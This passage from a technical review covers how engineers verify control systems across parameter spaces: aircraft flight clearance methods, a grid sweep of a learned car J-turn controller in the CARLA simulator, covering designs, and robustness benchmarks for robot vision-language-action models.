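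The fifth step of mu-analysis also uses a grid, because the software calculates μ only at selected frequencies. In another test with 50 frequencies, the bounds peaked at no more than about 0.35. Using 100 frequencies made the estimate worse. The peak was lower still, because the new frequencies did not include the old ones and were all farther from the true peak. When Bates and colleagues let an optimiser vary the frequency as well, it found a peak of 0.86. The first result implied that the parameters could move almost three times as far as their ranges allow before the requirement failed. The correct figure was about 1.16 times, so the aircraft still passed.

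To use the method, Bates and colleagues also had to insert each uncertainty into the aircraft model's block diagram and then replace the whole nonlinear model with a linear one, calculated once at the nominal values. Changing the inertia or the centre of gravity would also change that linear model, but the method ignores this. In a check at one flight condition, the simplified model followed the full one well for small control inputs at nominal values, and less well when they set the uncertain parameters at random. The worst case for the simplified model is therefore not exactly the worst case for the aircraft.

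They also could not easily treat speed or angle of attack as an uncertain parameter in this form, so they repeated the analysis at seven flight conditions. Results at 90 and 110 knots provide no guarantee at 100. Mu-analysis replaced the check of parameter corners, but they still needed a grid over the flight envelope.

### The industry's verdict on five techniques

The Harrier study was part of a larger project by the Group for Aeronautical Research and Technology in Europe (GARTEUR). From 1999 to 2002, 19 companies, research institutes and universities examined whether new techniques could improve flight clearance. Seven teams applied five techniques to a model of a generic fighter. Ten flight control specialists from industry then read the teams' reports and rated each technique on how widely it applies, how cautious it is, how reliably it finds the worst cases and how much effort it takes.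 Selier and colleagues summarise the results:

| Technique | What it does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mu-analysis | Finds the smallest change in the parameters that breaks the requirement | Can clear a whole region in one test, but is too cautious for clearance at present and can't readily handle nonlinear behaviour over time |
| ν-gap analysis | Measures how much a parameter changes the system's behaviour | Good for finding the influential parameters, but limited to stability margins |
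| Polynomial-based analysis | Checks the uncertain coefficients of the equation that determines stability | Useful for a closer look near the limits, but slow and limited to linear criteria |
| Bifurcation analysis | Follows the aircraft's steady states as a parameter changes | Links problems to their physical causes, but may miss the worst case |
| Worst-case search | Uses optimisation to find the parameter values with the smallest margin | The most promising, because it works with any criterion that engineers can write as a formula |

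The specialists preferred worst-case search even though it can't guarantee finding the worst case. A method that is too cautious also has a drawback, since it leads to flight restrictions the aircraft doesn't need. Worst-case search can work directly with the full nonlinear simulation, so engineers don't have to build a special model. This matters even more for airliners than for fighters, because airliner clearance relies more on nonlinear analysis.

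These verdicts rest on 21 questionnaires, or about four per technique. The specialists judged the techniques from the teams' own reports, without applying them. Selier and colleagues therefore describe the project as an exploration of techniques at different stages of maturity rather than a final comparison.

### Clearing a region or finding a failure

A later European project, COFCLUO, ran from February 2007 to January 2010 and applied optimisation to the clearance of a passenger aircraft. Airbus supplied the test problems. At the time, Airbus relied mainly on grids and *Monte Carlo* simulation, which tests randomly drawn conditions. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, Airbus hoped to detect worst cases faster or to clear continuous regions instead of separate points.

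The project developed a family of methods for each aim. The first uses a simplified model to try to prove that a whole region is safe. If the proof succeeds, the region is safe, provided the model is accurate enough. If it fails, the region may still be safe. The second searches the full nonlinear model for the worst case. These searches can find failures but can't prove that there are none, unless the optimiser is guaranteed to find the lowest margin anywhere in the region.

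*D2.3.5 Final Report WP2.3* (Garulli, Masi and colleagues, 2010) describes how software tries to prove stability. The software searches for an energy-like measure of the aircraft's disturbance that always shrinks, for every parameter value in the region. Finding one proves stability. If the search fails, a more complicated measure might still exist, so stability remains undecided.

To get an answer for as much of the region as possible, they divided it into tiles:

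1. Treat the whole region as one tile.
2. Test a grid of ten levels per parameter inside the tile. If any point is unstable, skip the proof.
3. Otherwise, try to prove that the tile is stable.
4. If the tile isn't cleared, halve each of its sides and repeat the procedure for the smaller tiles, down to a minimum size.

The resulting map shows cleared tiles in green, tiles with a known unstable point in red and undecided tiles in white. Garulli and colleagues compared six versions of the proof over a region of flight speeds and Mach numbers. Only the most demanding version left no tiles undecided, and it took 30 hours. The others left up to 1.25 per cent of the clearable area undecided.

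The calculation time grew quickly with the number of parameters, but it also depended on how the parameters entered the model. The table shows the fastest and slowest versions of the proof that cleared the entire region. The third column gives the number of times the uncertain parameters appear in the simplified model.

| What varies | Parameters | Appearances in the model | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
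| Fuel in the central tank | 1 | 16 | 4 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Central tank, centre of gravity | 2 | 18 | 9 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Central and outer tanks | 2 | 50 | 6 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Both tanks, centre of gravity | 3 | 50 | 18 minutes | 327 hours |
| Both tanks, payload | 3 | 79 | 34 hours | 143 hours |

In the two-parameter problem, replacing the centre of gravity with the outer tank raised the fastest running time from 9 seconds to 6 minutes. The running time depended just as much on the choice of proof. With both tanks and the centre of gravity as parameters, one version of the proof took 18 minutes and another took almost two weeks. Garulli and colleagues found no way to tell in advance which version would be fastest.

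Changing the acceptance criterion had an even larger effect. When every disturbance had to die away, tiles with unstable points covered at least 90 per cent of the region in eight models with varying mass and centre of gravity. Garulli and colleagues then allowed disturbances to grow if they took more than 6 seconds to double, which leaves a pilot time to react. Under this criterion, the entire region passed in all eight models, each with a single proof that took three to seven minutes.

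The proofs cover every point in a tile, but only for the simplified model. The engineers measure its error by comparing it with the original aircraft models at the points of a grid. Garulli and colleagues warn that this can underestimate the error, because they fitted the simplified model at those same points. They recommend a much denser grid for the check, but COFCLUO had only a coarse one. So the guarantee for the continuous region still depends on a comparison at isolated points. Building the simplified model also usually required manual work.

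The main danger with search methods is stopping at a combination that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. *Differential evolution* reduces this risk by keeping many combinations and mixing them to create new ones. *Hybrid Optimisation schemes for the clearance of flight control laws* combines it with a local search, which follows the slope from a promising candidate to the nearest low point. On a detailed model of a high-performance aircraft, the hybrid showed promise for making the search faster and more reliable.

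Airbus intended to use some of the project's methods in its own development work. According to CORDIS, Airbus might propose them to the authorities for official clearance once it had gained confidence in them.

### A high-altitude aircraft in 2025

*Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* (Weiser, 2025) describes how the German Aerospace Center used a grid, a worst-case search and random simulations in turn to clear the control software of HAP-ALPHA, an unmanned solar aircraft. The aircraft has a wingspan of 27 metres, weighs only 136 kilograms and is meant to fly at up to 80,000 feet. Gusts are a major threat because it is so light and slow.

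The engineers ran the grid first, with the aerodynamic coefficients at their nominal values. For gusts, it covered three altitudes, four airspeeds, three gust lengths and four gust directions, or 144 conditions for each autopilot setting. Together with tests of pilot commands and equipment faults, the grid took about two hours on a 16-core computer, so the engineers could rerun it after every major change to the software. Between 4 and 5 per cent of the tests failed. Some of these were false alarms, in which the software had correctly overridden a command to protect the aircraft. Most failures occurred in the tests with disturbances, where strong gusts pushed the aircraft past its limits before the controls could respond.

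The second step was a worst-case search over 11 parameters. Six were aerodynamic coefficients, each uncertain by 15 per cent either way, and the others were the centre of gravity, altitude, airspeed, gust length and gust direction. A grid with ten levels for each would have had 100 billion points. The search looked for the worst value of six quantities and found violations in three:

- The load factor, which is the lift divided by the weight, reached 2.39, above the limit of 2.
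- The airspeed rose to 1.08 times the speed that the aircraft must never exceed. The limit was 0.99.
- In another case, the aircraft slowed until its stall speed was 1.04 times its airspeed. The limit was 0.97.

The highest load factor occurred at the top airspeed of 12 m/s, in an almost vertical gust 14 metres long. Gust lengths ranged from 5 to 100 metres, so a corner test would have tried only those two values and could have missed this case. Most of the aerodynamic coefficients were also inside their ranges, but this has little significance. Weiser found in later simulations that changing them together with the centre of gravity had no visible effect on the load factor, so the search could have returned any values for them. Bates and colleagues had been able to rule out this objection for the Harrier.

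In the third step, Weiser ran 3,000 random simulations with each of four parameter sets, the nominal set and those from the three violations. None of the 12,000 runs was worse than the worst cases from the search. This supports the search result, but within each set the runs varied only altitude, airspeed and the gust. The seven parameters for the aerodynamic coefficients and the centre of gravity took only four combinations of values, so the runs couldn't have revealed a worse combination.

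The random runs did help explain the violations. Stall and overspeed occurred only with the parameter sets the search had found for them, while the load factor exceeded its limit with all four sets. Weiser concluded that further tuning of the control software was unlikely to help with the load factor, and that operators should instead restrict the gusts in which the aircraft may fly.

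## A learned J-turn manoeuvre tested on a full six-parameter grid

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) ran every combination of six parameters for a car that performs a stunt turn. The engineers who cleared the Harrier and HAP-ALPHA never did this with their uncertain parameters. The full grid was feasible because each parameter had only two to four levels. With the full results stored, they could also check how much a search with fewer runs would have missed.

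In a J-turn, the car accelerates backwards, turns its steering to full lock, spins 180 degrees while it keeps travelling in the same direction, and then drives away forwards. Engineers study such manoeuvres for emergencies in which braking can no longer prevent a collision. The outcome depends mostly on timing, because a controller that starts or stops steering at the wrong moment can't correct the mistake afterwards.

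The policy, G-Maneuver, plans the whole turn in advance as a schedule of five phases: reverse acceleration, reverse steering, counter-steering, forward acceleration and braking. Each phase has fixed commands and a condition that ends it. The two most important conditions are the *reverse-speed threshold*, the speed at which the car stops accelerating backwards and starts to steer, and the *heading threshold*, the angle through which it has turned when counter-steering begins.

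The command schedule comes from *ManeuverGPT* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025), in which one language-model agent proposed the commands and another checked them against physical limits. After each simulated run, the system described the errors in words, such as an overshoot of 12 degrees, and the agents revised the commands. The sedan ended within 10 degrees of a perfect half turn in 90.11 per cent of its runs, and the sports coupe in 70.57 per cent. Both figures cover runs made while the agents were still revising the commands, so they describe a tuning process rather than a single fixed policy.

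### The acceptance test and the grid

Chandra Shekar and colleagues accept a trial only if it meets two requirements:

1. *Completion*: the car turns through 170 to 190 degrees while the controller is active.
2. *Recoverability*: during the last half second before the controller hands back control, the car rotates at no more than 20 degrees per second, and the angle between where it points and where it is going (the *sideslip*) stays within 15 degrees.

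The score used to develop the policy combined the final heading with collisions and jerkiness, so a car that was still sliding when it happened to point the right way could score as well as one that had settled.

The grid had these levels:

| Parameter | Levels |
|---|---|
| Weather, with its friction coefficient | clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) |
| Wait between placing the car in the scene and starting the turn | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s |
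| Reverse-speed threshold | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s |
| Heading threshold | 75°, 90°, 105° |
| Time of day | day, night |
| Time the run continues after the turn | 0, 5, 10 s |

That makes 4·4·4·3·2·3 = 1,152 combinations. The team ran each one once in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with no other vehicles or obstacles in the scene. They included the last two parameters, which should not affect the turn, to check the test setup.

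### Where the turn works

The car completed the turn in only 215 trials (18.7 per cent), and 195 (16.9 per cent) also met the second requirement. In most of the others it turned too little, including 299 trials in which it rotated by less than 30 degrees. It turned too far in 271 trials.

The acceptance rates for the two thresholds show where the successes are. Each cell of the table covers 96 trials.

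| Reverse-speed threshold | Heading 75° | Heading 90° | Heading 105° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 43.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 m/s | 37.5–56.2% | 37.5–56.2% | 37.5–56.2% |
| 14 m/s | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 m/s | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Six of the twelve combinations never pass, and the best one passes 56.2 per cent of the time. At 10 m/s, counter-steering later raises the acceptance rate. At 6 m/s, it prevents the car from completing the turn, perhaps because the car runs out of speed before it reaches the later threshold.

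This interaction would mislead an engineer who tests one parameter at a time. Suppose the engineer starts from 10 m/s and 75 degrees. Lowering only the speed to 6 m/s still gives 43.8 per cent success, and raising only the heading threshold to 105 degrees increases the success rate. Each change looks harmless alone, but all 96 trials fail when both are made. If the engineer instead starts from 10 m/s and 105 degrees, every change of speed gives zero successes, so the engineer would conclude that 6 m/s never works and miss the successes at 75 degrees.

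The wait before the start had an even stronger effect. None of the 288 trials with a wait of 0.5 seconds passed, in any weather or at any threshold. Longer waits gave pass rates of 17.0 to 27.1 per cent. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the car is still settling on its suspension after the simulator places it on the road, so the turn starts from a state that never occurred during the policy's development.

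### How another score picked the wrong setting

The team's test software also had a built-in score. It accepted any heading change between 155 and 205 degrees, provided the simulator recorded no collision. It measured the heading change over the whole run, including the time after the controller had handed back control.

The built-in score passed 156 trials, or 13.5 per cent. The stricter test passed more, 16.9 per cent, even though its heading tolerance is less than half as wide. Only 80 trials passed both tests. Of the other 76 trials that passed the built-in score, 64 never completed the turn under control, and most of these stopped near 158 degrees. The remaining 12 completed it but hadn't settled.

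The built-in score also failed 115 trials that the stricter test passed. It failed 73 of these only because the simulator falsely reported a collision while resetting the scene. In the other 42, the heading drifted after the turn.

The built-in score and the stricter test differ most on which thresholds to use. The built-in score rates 18 m/s, the highest speed on the grid, with 105 degrees as the best combination, at 54.2 per cent. Under the stricter test, none of the 96 trials at this setting completes the turn. The car typically turns 158 degrees with the controller active and reaches 180 degrees only by coasting afterwards.

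In the oil-rig study, tightening a tolerance moved the envelope's edge. Here the built-in score also measures the heading over a different period, and the region chosen using that score doesn't overlap with the true one. Overall pass rates would not have shown this, so engineers need to compare two criteria point by point.

### An adaptive search on the same grid

To reduce the number of trials, Chandra Shekar and colleagues designed a search that uses fixed rules instead of a Gaussian process. It has four stages:

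1. *Corners.* Test all 32 corners of the box formed by the five parameters that have a natural order, in each of the four weathers. This takes 128 trials.
2. *Bisection.* Wherever one trial passes and another on the same line fails, test the point halfway between them. Repeat until the pass and the failure are neighbours. This took 60 trials.
3. *Interior probes.* Test the middle levels of every parameter, in case the outcome there differs from the corners, and bisect again around these points. The probes took 32 trials.
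4. *Tracing.* Test every neighbour of each accepted point, then the neighbours of any new accepted points, until none are left. This took 411 trials.

The search repeats the second and fourth stages until they add no new points. The team replayed the search on the stored results, so they needed no new simulations. It stopped after 631 trials, or 54.8 per cent of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted points.

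The search identified the four threshold combinations that pass most often, and it found that every point at the shortest wait fails. It missed 14 accepted points, which lie in two small isolated groups at a heading threshold of 75 degrees, with 12 at 14 m/s and 2 at 18 m/s. At that heading threshold, the search had tried 36 points at 14 m/s and 32 at 18 m/s, and all of them failed.

The corners were a poor place to start. Half of them have the shortest wait, which always fails, and only one pair of extreme thresholds, 6 m/s with 75 degrees, gave any successes during the search, so at most 16 of the 128 corners can have passed. Most of the J-turn's successes lie between the corners, as the Harrier's worst case sometimes did.

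To judge a search, an engineer also needs to know how much it has missed. The team first measured the share of each parameter's levels that the search had tried at least once. This reached its maximum of 1, but four well-chosen trials would have been enough, since no parameter has more than four levels. They also measured the share of boundary points the search found, which was 92.8 per cent. This second measure is far more informative, but the team could calculate it only because they had already run the full grid.

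### Why following the boundary saves so little

The search concentrates on the boundary, which Chandra Shekar and colleagues define as the accepted points with at least one rejected neighbour. All 195 accepted points have such a neighbour, so the envelope has no interior for the search to skip.

The table of thresholds shows why. At 90 and 105 degrees, only 10 m/s ever works, so much of the envelope is only one speed level thick, and every accepted point there has failures at the speeds on either side. The accepted points at 6, 14 and 18 m/s are all next to a combination at 90 degrees that never passes.

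Finer levels would create some interior, but not much when there are many parameters. Suppose an envelope spans ten levels on every axis and is surrounded by failures. The points without a failing neighbour then span eight levels on every axis. They make up 64 per cent of the envelope with two parameters, 26 per cent with six and 17 per cent with eight.

With m levels for each of d parameters, a grid has m^d points. A simple boundary has d − 1 dimensions and passes close to about m^(d−1) of those points, so following it reduces the number of runs by a factor of roughly m. That saving is large with 100 levels per axis but small with three or four, and the search also has to find the boundary and test points on both sides of it. For the J-turn, following the boundary reduced the number of runs by a factor of 1.8.

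Castro, Willett and Nowak, in *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning*, prove a version of this for noisy measurements of a function that is constant except where it jumps at a boundary, much like a map of passes and failures. With d parameters, the worst-case error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d) if an engineer fixes all n test points in advance, and no faster than n^(−1/(d−1)) if each point can depend on earlier results. Halving the error with six parameters therefore takes 64 times as many runs with fixed points and 32 times as many with the best possible adaptive method. With eight parameters, the factors are 256 and 128. When the function varies smoothly everywhere, choosing points adaptively doesn't improve the rate.

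Their own method uses half of its runs for a rough preview of the whole space and the other half near the boundaries found there. They warn that if the preview misses part of the boundary, the error carries over into the final result, as happened with the J-turn's two islands.

Much larger savings are possible if the boundary has a simple shape. Gorodetsky and Marzouk (2014), in *Efficient Localization of Discontinuities in Complex Computational Simulations*, fitted a smooth surface to the boundary with a support vector machine and tested new points close to it. They tried this on a model of two interacting genes with four varying parameters, whose output jumps between two levels. Their method needed an average of 127 runs to classify 99 per cent of the parameter space correctly. An earlier method that follows the boundary in fixed steps needed 31,379, and one that keeps subdividing the space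 needed 91,250.

The boundary in that model is almost flat, so a few points are enough to describe it. If the method continues until every part of the boundary is near a tested point, the number of runs again grows exponentially with the boundary's dimension. The method therefore saves runs by assuming that the boundary has a simple shape. That assumption would be risky for the J-turn, where the effect of one threshold reverses depending on the value of the other and there are separate islands.

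### Dropping parameters that have no effect

The time of day and the time after the turn made almost no difference. Acceptance was 16.8 per cent by day and 17.0 per cent at night, and it stayed between 16.7 and 17.2 per cent for the three follow times. Dropping these two parameters leaves 4·4·4·3 = 192 grid points, a sixth of the original number. This saves many more points than the search did and misses no part of the envelope. The team had expected the two parameters to have no effect, but confirmed this only by running the sweep.

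A small trial beforehand could have supported the decision. For example, testing all six combinations of the two parameters at 20 of the 192 conditions takes 120 runs, and one run at each of the other 172 brings the total to 292. However, a parameter seems to have no effect wherever the turn fails anyway, and five trials in six failed. If the engineer chose the 20 conditions at random, the turn would succeed in only about three of them. The engineer would also miss any effect that appears only in the untested conditions.

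Some methods need fewer runs when some parameters are irrelevant, even if nobody has identified those parameters in advance. Gorodetsky and Marzouk tested a function of 20 parameters whose value jumps at the surface of a small sphere defined by only three of them. Their method needed about 475 runs to classify 93 per cent of the points near the surface correctly, compared with about 10,000 for the method that follows the boundary. But the search started at the centre of the sphere, which fills only a thousandth of the space, so 475 runs scattered at random would probably all have missed it.

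The two irrelevant parameters happened to give the team six runs of each condition, and these runs show that CARLA doesn't always repeat its results. Three runs that differ only in the follow time should be identical until the turn is over, so the number of accepted trials should be a multiple of three both by day and at night. It was 97 by day and 98 at night, so in at least one condition for each, the car must have passed in some runs and failed in others.

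This agrees with the findings of Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. They repeated the same CARLA scenarios with vehicles and pedestrians, whose positions deviated from the average by up to 59 centimetres. The deviations stayed below 1 centimetre only if the computer was at most 75 per cent busy and the run stopped at the first vehicle collision. One likely cause is that a game engine divides its work among several processor cores, which may finish in a different order each time.

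*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) ran every CARLA test case five times and recorded how often each verdict occurred. Five runs per point on the J-turn grid would have taken 5,760 trials. Each point was run only once, so some points near the boundary have the wrong label, and the 2 accepted trials out of 96 at 18 m/s may have passed by luck.

### What 16.9 per cent measures

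Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute almost all of the drop, from the 90.11 per cent reported during development to 16.9 per cent, to the test conditions. But the reverse-speed and heading thresholds are settings of the policy, and changing them produces a different controller, so the sweep pools the results of twelve controllers. For any one controller, the environment consists of the weather and the wait, so the operating envelope maps only 16 conditions.

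Varying the thresholds is useful because it shows how much it matters if the controller switches phases too early or too late. But the speed levels are 4 m/s apart, far more than the likely error of a working speed sensor.

The pass rate also depends on which levels the team chose, even when the policy stays the same. Leaving out 14 and 18 m/s removes half the trials but only 14 successes, which raises the rate to 31.4 per cent. Leaving out the shortest wait as well raises it to 41.9 per cent. Adding to the full grid a fifth speed at which every trial fails would lower the rate to 13.5 per cent. The pass rate is not the probability that a turn succeeds on the road, because the grid gives every combination equal weight. A quarter of the trials have fog and a quarter have the shortest wait, however often a driver would meet those conditions.

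The best threshold combination gives a fairer comparison with the development figure of 90.11 per cent. With it, the policy passed 54 of 96 trials, none of them with the shortest wait. Only 14 trials in fog succeeded on the entire grid, so at least 40 of these successes came in other weather. This combination had 54 trials without fog or the shortest wait, so the policy passed between 74 and 100 per cent of them. Choosing the best combination after seeing the results inflates its pass rate somewhat, but the range includes 90.11 per cent, so the policy may do about as well as reported when the thresholds are right and the car has settled.

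The weather results are hard to interpret. Acceptance was 20.1 per cent in clear and cloudy conditions, 22.6 per cent in rain and 4.9 per cent in fog. Rain has by far the lowest friction but the highest acceptance rate. In fog the friction is nearly normal, but the car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s when the trials began. As Chandra Shekar and colleagues acknowledge, the sweep can't separate the effects of fog and initial speed. Running more combinations of the same kind wouldn't help, because fog and the initial speed always change together.

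### Errors in the simulator

The sweep maps where the policy works in CARLA, where some of the simulated physics is wrong. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, tyres can accelerate a car sideways at no more than about 0.9 g, but the peak sideways acceleration in the accepted trials averaged 17.0 m/s², or 1.7 g. In a separate set of 98 runs under the development conditions, it reached about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt.

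The team discovered the error by comparing the simulator with two J-turns by a real car, a Mini Cooper with a steering robot, in an empty car park:

| Measurement | First real turn | Second real turn | Average of accepted simulated turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
| Peak rotation rate | 40.0°/s | 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
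| Peak roll angle | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

A stronger sideways acceleration should make a car lean more, but the simulated car leaned only about a tenth as much as the real one. The team suspects the simulated suspension is too stiff.

Both of the map's environment parameters depend on the doubtful parts of the simulator. Weather acts through the tyre forces, and if the simulated tyres can exceed the friction limit, that might explain why rain did no harm. The failure after a short wait probably depends on how the suspension settles, so a real car might recover sooner or later than the simulated one.

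Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the turn carries over from simulation to the real car, even though the forces don't. The heading changes support this, although the second turn met the 10-degree tolerance by only 0.7 degrees. The agreement in peak sideslip, 87.6 degrees in reality and about 85 in simulation, is weaker evidence. The car had no sideslip sensor, so the team calculated sideslip from the heading, assuming the car kept travelling in a straight line. Under that assumption, any half turn gives a peak close to 90 degrees.

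They also report that the real and simulated rotation rates match once they allow for speed. But both real turns took place at about 6 m/s, and their peak rates differ by a factor of three, so those rates can't both be close to the simulated value. The plot comparing the traces can't be used to check the match, because the team compressed the real rotation to 1.5 seconds and rescaled its rate before drawing it.

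For safety, the team made both real turns at a speed where the simulator predicts the turn can succeed. In simulation, 43.8 per cent of trials at 6 m/s with a heading threshold of 75 degrees passed. If the real success rate were the same, two successes in a row would happen about one time in five, so the real turns neither confirm nor contradict the simulated rate. They also provide no evidence about where the real boundary lies, since neither took place where the simulator predicts failure. Chandra Shekar and colleagues propose running the next real trials in those regions, where a failed turn could end in a rollover.

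## Robot arms with eight or more parameters

A robot arm's success can depend on many more parameters than the J-turn's six, from the object's friction to the camera angle. With 21 parameters at three levels each, a full grid has 3²¹ points, or about 10.5 billion. At 10 seconds per run, running them all would take about 3,300 years.

### Changing one parameter at a time

The alternative that needs the fewest runs starts from a baseline, with every parameter at its usual value, and changes one parameter at a time to each of its other two levels. With 21 parameters, that takes one baseline run plus two runs per parameter, or 43 runs in about seven minutes. Each further parameter adds two runs instead of tripling the total.

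These 43 runs reveal any failure that a single tested change causes. They provide no information about interactions, because every run keeps at least 20 of the 21 parameters at their baseline values. The 21 parameters form 210 pairs with nine combinations of levels each, for a total of 1,890 combinations. The 43 runs include 1,050 of them. The missing 840 are those in which both parameters differ from the baseline, such as a slippery object that is also heavy. The J-turn's two thresholds failed in a combination of this kind.

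### Covering every pair of levels

A *covering design* chooses the runs so that every combination of levels of any two parameters occurs at least once. Nine runs are enough for four parameters with three levels each:

| Run | Friction | Mass | Object size | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | light | small | dim |
| 2 | low | medium | medium | normal |
| 3 | low | heavy | large | bright |
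| 4 | medium | light | medium | bright |
| 5 | medium | medium | large | dim |
| 6 | medium | heavy | small | normal |
| 7 | high | light | large | normal |
| 8 | high | medium | small | bright |
| 9 | high | heavy | medium | dim |

Any two columns of the nine-run table contain all nine combinations of levels. The full grid would take 81 runs. Changing one parameter at a time would also take nine runs, but those would include only 30 of the 54 pairs of levels.

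The same table can handle 21 parameters if its columns are labeled A to D and each parameter has a different three-letter code, such as ABA or CDD. Each parameter follows the column named by its first letter in the first nine runs, its second letter in the next nine, and its third letter in the last nine. Any two codes differ in at least one position. In the nine runs for that position, the two parameters follow different columns and so go through all nine combinations of their settings. The design therefore covers all 1,890 pairs of settings in 27 runs, compared with 43 runs for the one-at-a-time design. There are 64 possible codes, so the same 27 runs could cover up to 64 parameters.

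Covering every triple of levels takes more work. With 21 parameters there are 35,910 triples, and a set of 280 random runs misses fewer than one of them on average. At least one such set must therefore miss none, so 280 runs are enough, although finding the right ones takes some computation.

Failures are harder to interpret in a covering design than in a one-at-a-time design, where the tester can tell the cause directly from the failure. If run 3 of the covering design fails, the cause could be the low friction, the heavy object, the bright light or some combination, and the tester needs more runs to find out.

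A design that covers pairs can also miss failures that need three particular levels at once, as in the braking example, where friction, gap and reaction time all had to get worse. The nine runs in the table include only 36 of the 108 possible triples. The chosen levels can also all fall outside a failure region. In the self-driving tests by Tu and colleagues, covering designs were no better than a coarse grid at finding failures.

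Testing parameters in pairs is enough if no failure requires more than two of them to change together. Tests of robot arms provide some evidence on whether this holds.

### Benchmarks that change one factor at a time

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many models succeed in more than 90 per cent of runs, but the test conditions are almost the same as those in training.

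*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, which vary seven factors: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. The paper divides these factors into 21 components, although its appendix defines only 20. According to *DIVA* (2026), which uses the benchmark, each variant belongs to one factor and is run once per evaluation. LIBERO-Plus is therefore a one-at-a-time design, but with more than a thousand variants per factor instead of two levels.

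Fei and colleagues tested ten models. The table gives the success rates of four of them, in per cent.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| Same, without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
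| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Changing one factor is often enough to cause failure, and the most harmful factors differ between models. π0 performs well with image noise but almost always fails from a new starting pose, while UniVLA does better with new poses than with noise.

The results for wording overstate how well the models follow instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success rate on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero because the models tended to carry out the original task. A policy can pass at every level of a parameter by ignoring it, so a wide envelope along that axis doesn't show that the policy handles the parameter well.

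Fei and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations that varied every factor except the starting pose. Success rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a changed camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a changed starting pose.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a second benchmark from the same month, varies the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the surroundings and the task itself. Three models that succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on LIBERO failed almost every time when the objects were moved or the task was modified. In a sweep over the distance moved, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 units, and that of the newer π0.5 beyond roughly 0.4. The arm kept reaching for the place where the object had been in training, even when the object was removed altogether. Testers can combine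 all the changes in LIBERO-PRO except changes of task, but the main results cover one kind of change at a time.

Changing the layout in LIBERO-Plus lowered π0's success rate by about 24 percentage points, while moving the objects in LIBERO-PRO lowered it to nearly zero. The results differ partly because the layout factor in LIBERO-Plus includes adding extra objects, which had little effect on π0. As with the hopper's extreme ranges, the size of a drop also depends on how far the testers move each parameter, so the sweep over distance is more informative.

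Newer models score higher on LIBERO-Plus. In 2025, the best model without special training scored 69.6 per cent. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0 per cent for a model that scores 96.8 per cent on LIBERO. *JevVLA* (2026) reports 80.2 per cent for another model, whose weakest factor is still the starting pose, at 65.6 per cent.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies under 22 changes that stay fixed during a run. Average success fell by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, depending on the policy. MolmoAct2 had the highest average success, at 71.2 per cent of runs overall, but it failed every run under the one change in the "execution" category. The benchmark also has 20 changes that happen during a run, such as an object moving. A grid would need more parameters to describe these, including when the change happens.

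### The same factors alone and together

Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of factors, but only on OpenVLA-OFT. They left out wording and tested the other six factors singly and in all 15 pairs. If two factors don't interact, each removes the same proportion of successes whether or not the other is present. With the rates in the table, a changed camera and image noise together should then give a success rate of 59.7 × 76.7/97.1, or about 47 per cent. They found consistently lower success rates for pairs than this rule predicts.

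These averages don't show which runs changed from success to failure. Sawada and Kasahara (2026) followed individual cases in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*. They fixed 400 cases, ten starting arrangements for each of LIBERO's 40 tasks, and gave each case its own settings for camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, wording and errors in the arm's movements. They ran every case seven times, once with each factor changed alone and once with all six changed together to those same settings. They repeated this at three levels of severity for six models.

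In an *emergent failure*, a case passes all six separate tests but fails the joint one. In a *compensated success*, a case fails at least one separate test but passes the joint one. At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT had 54 emergent failures and 55 compensated successes. Together these made up more than a quarter of the cases, but they nearly cancelled out in the total number of passes. The separate tests therefore predicted the size of the envelope well but not which cases belonged to it.

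Another model, VLA-JEPA, failed the joint test in 52 cases at the mildest severity, and 39 of these had passed every separate test. Separate tests alone would therefore have missed three quarters of the failures. At medium severity, 34.5 per cent of this model's cases switched between passing and failing, the highest share in the study.

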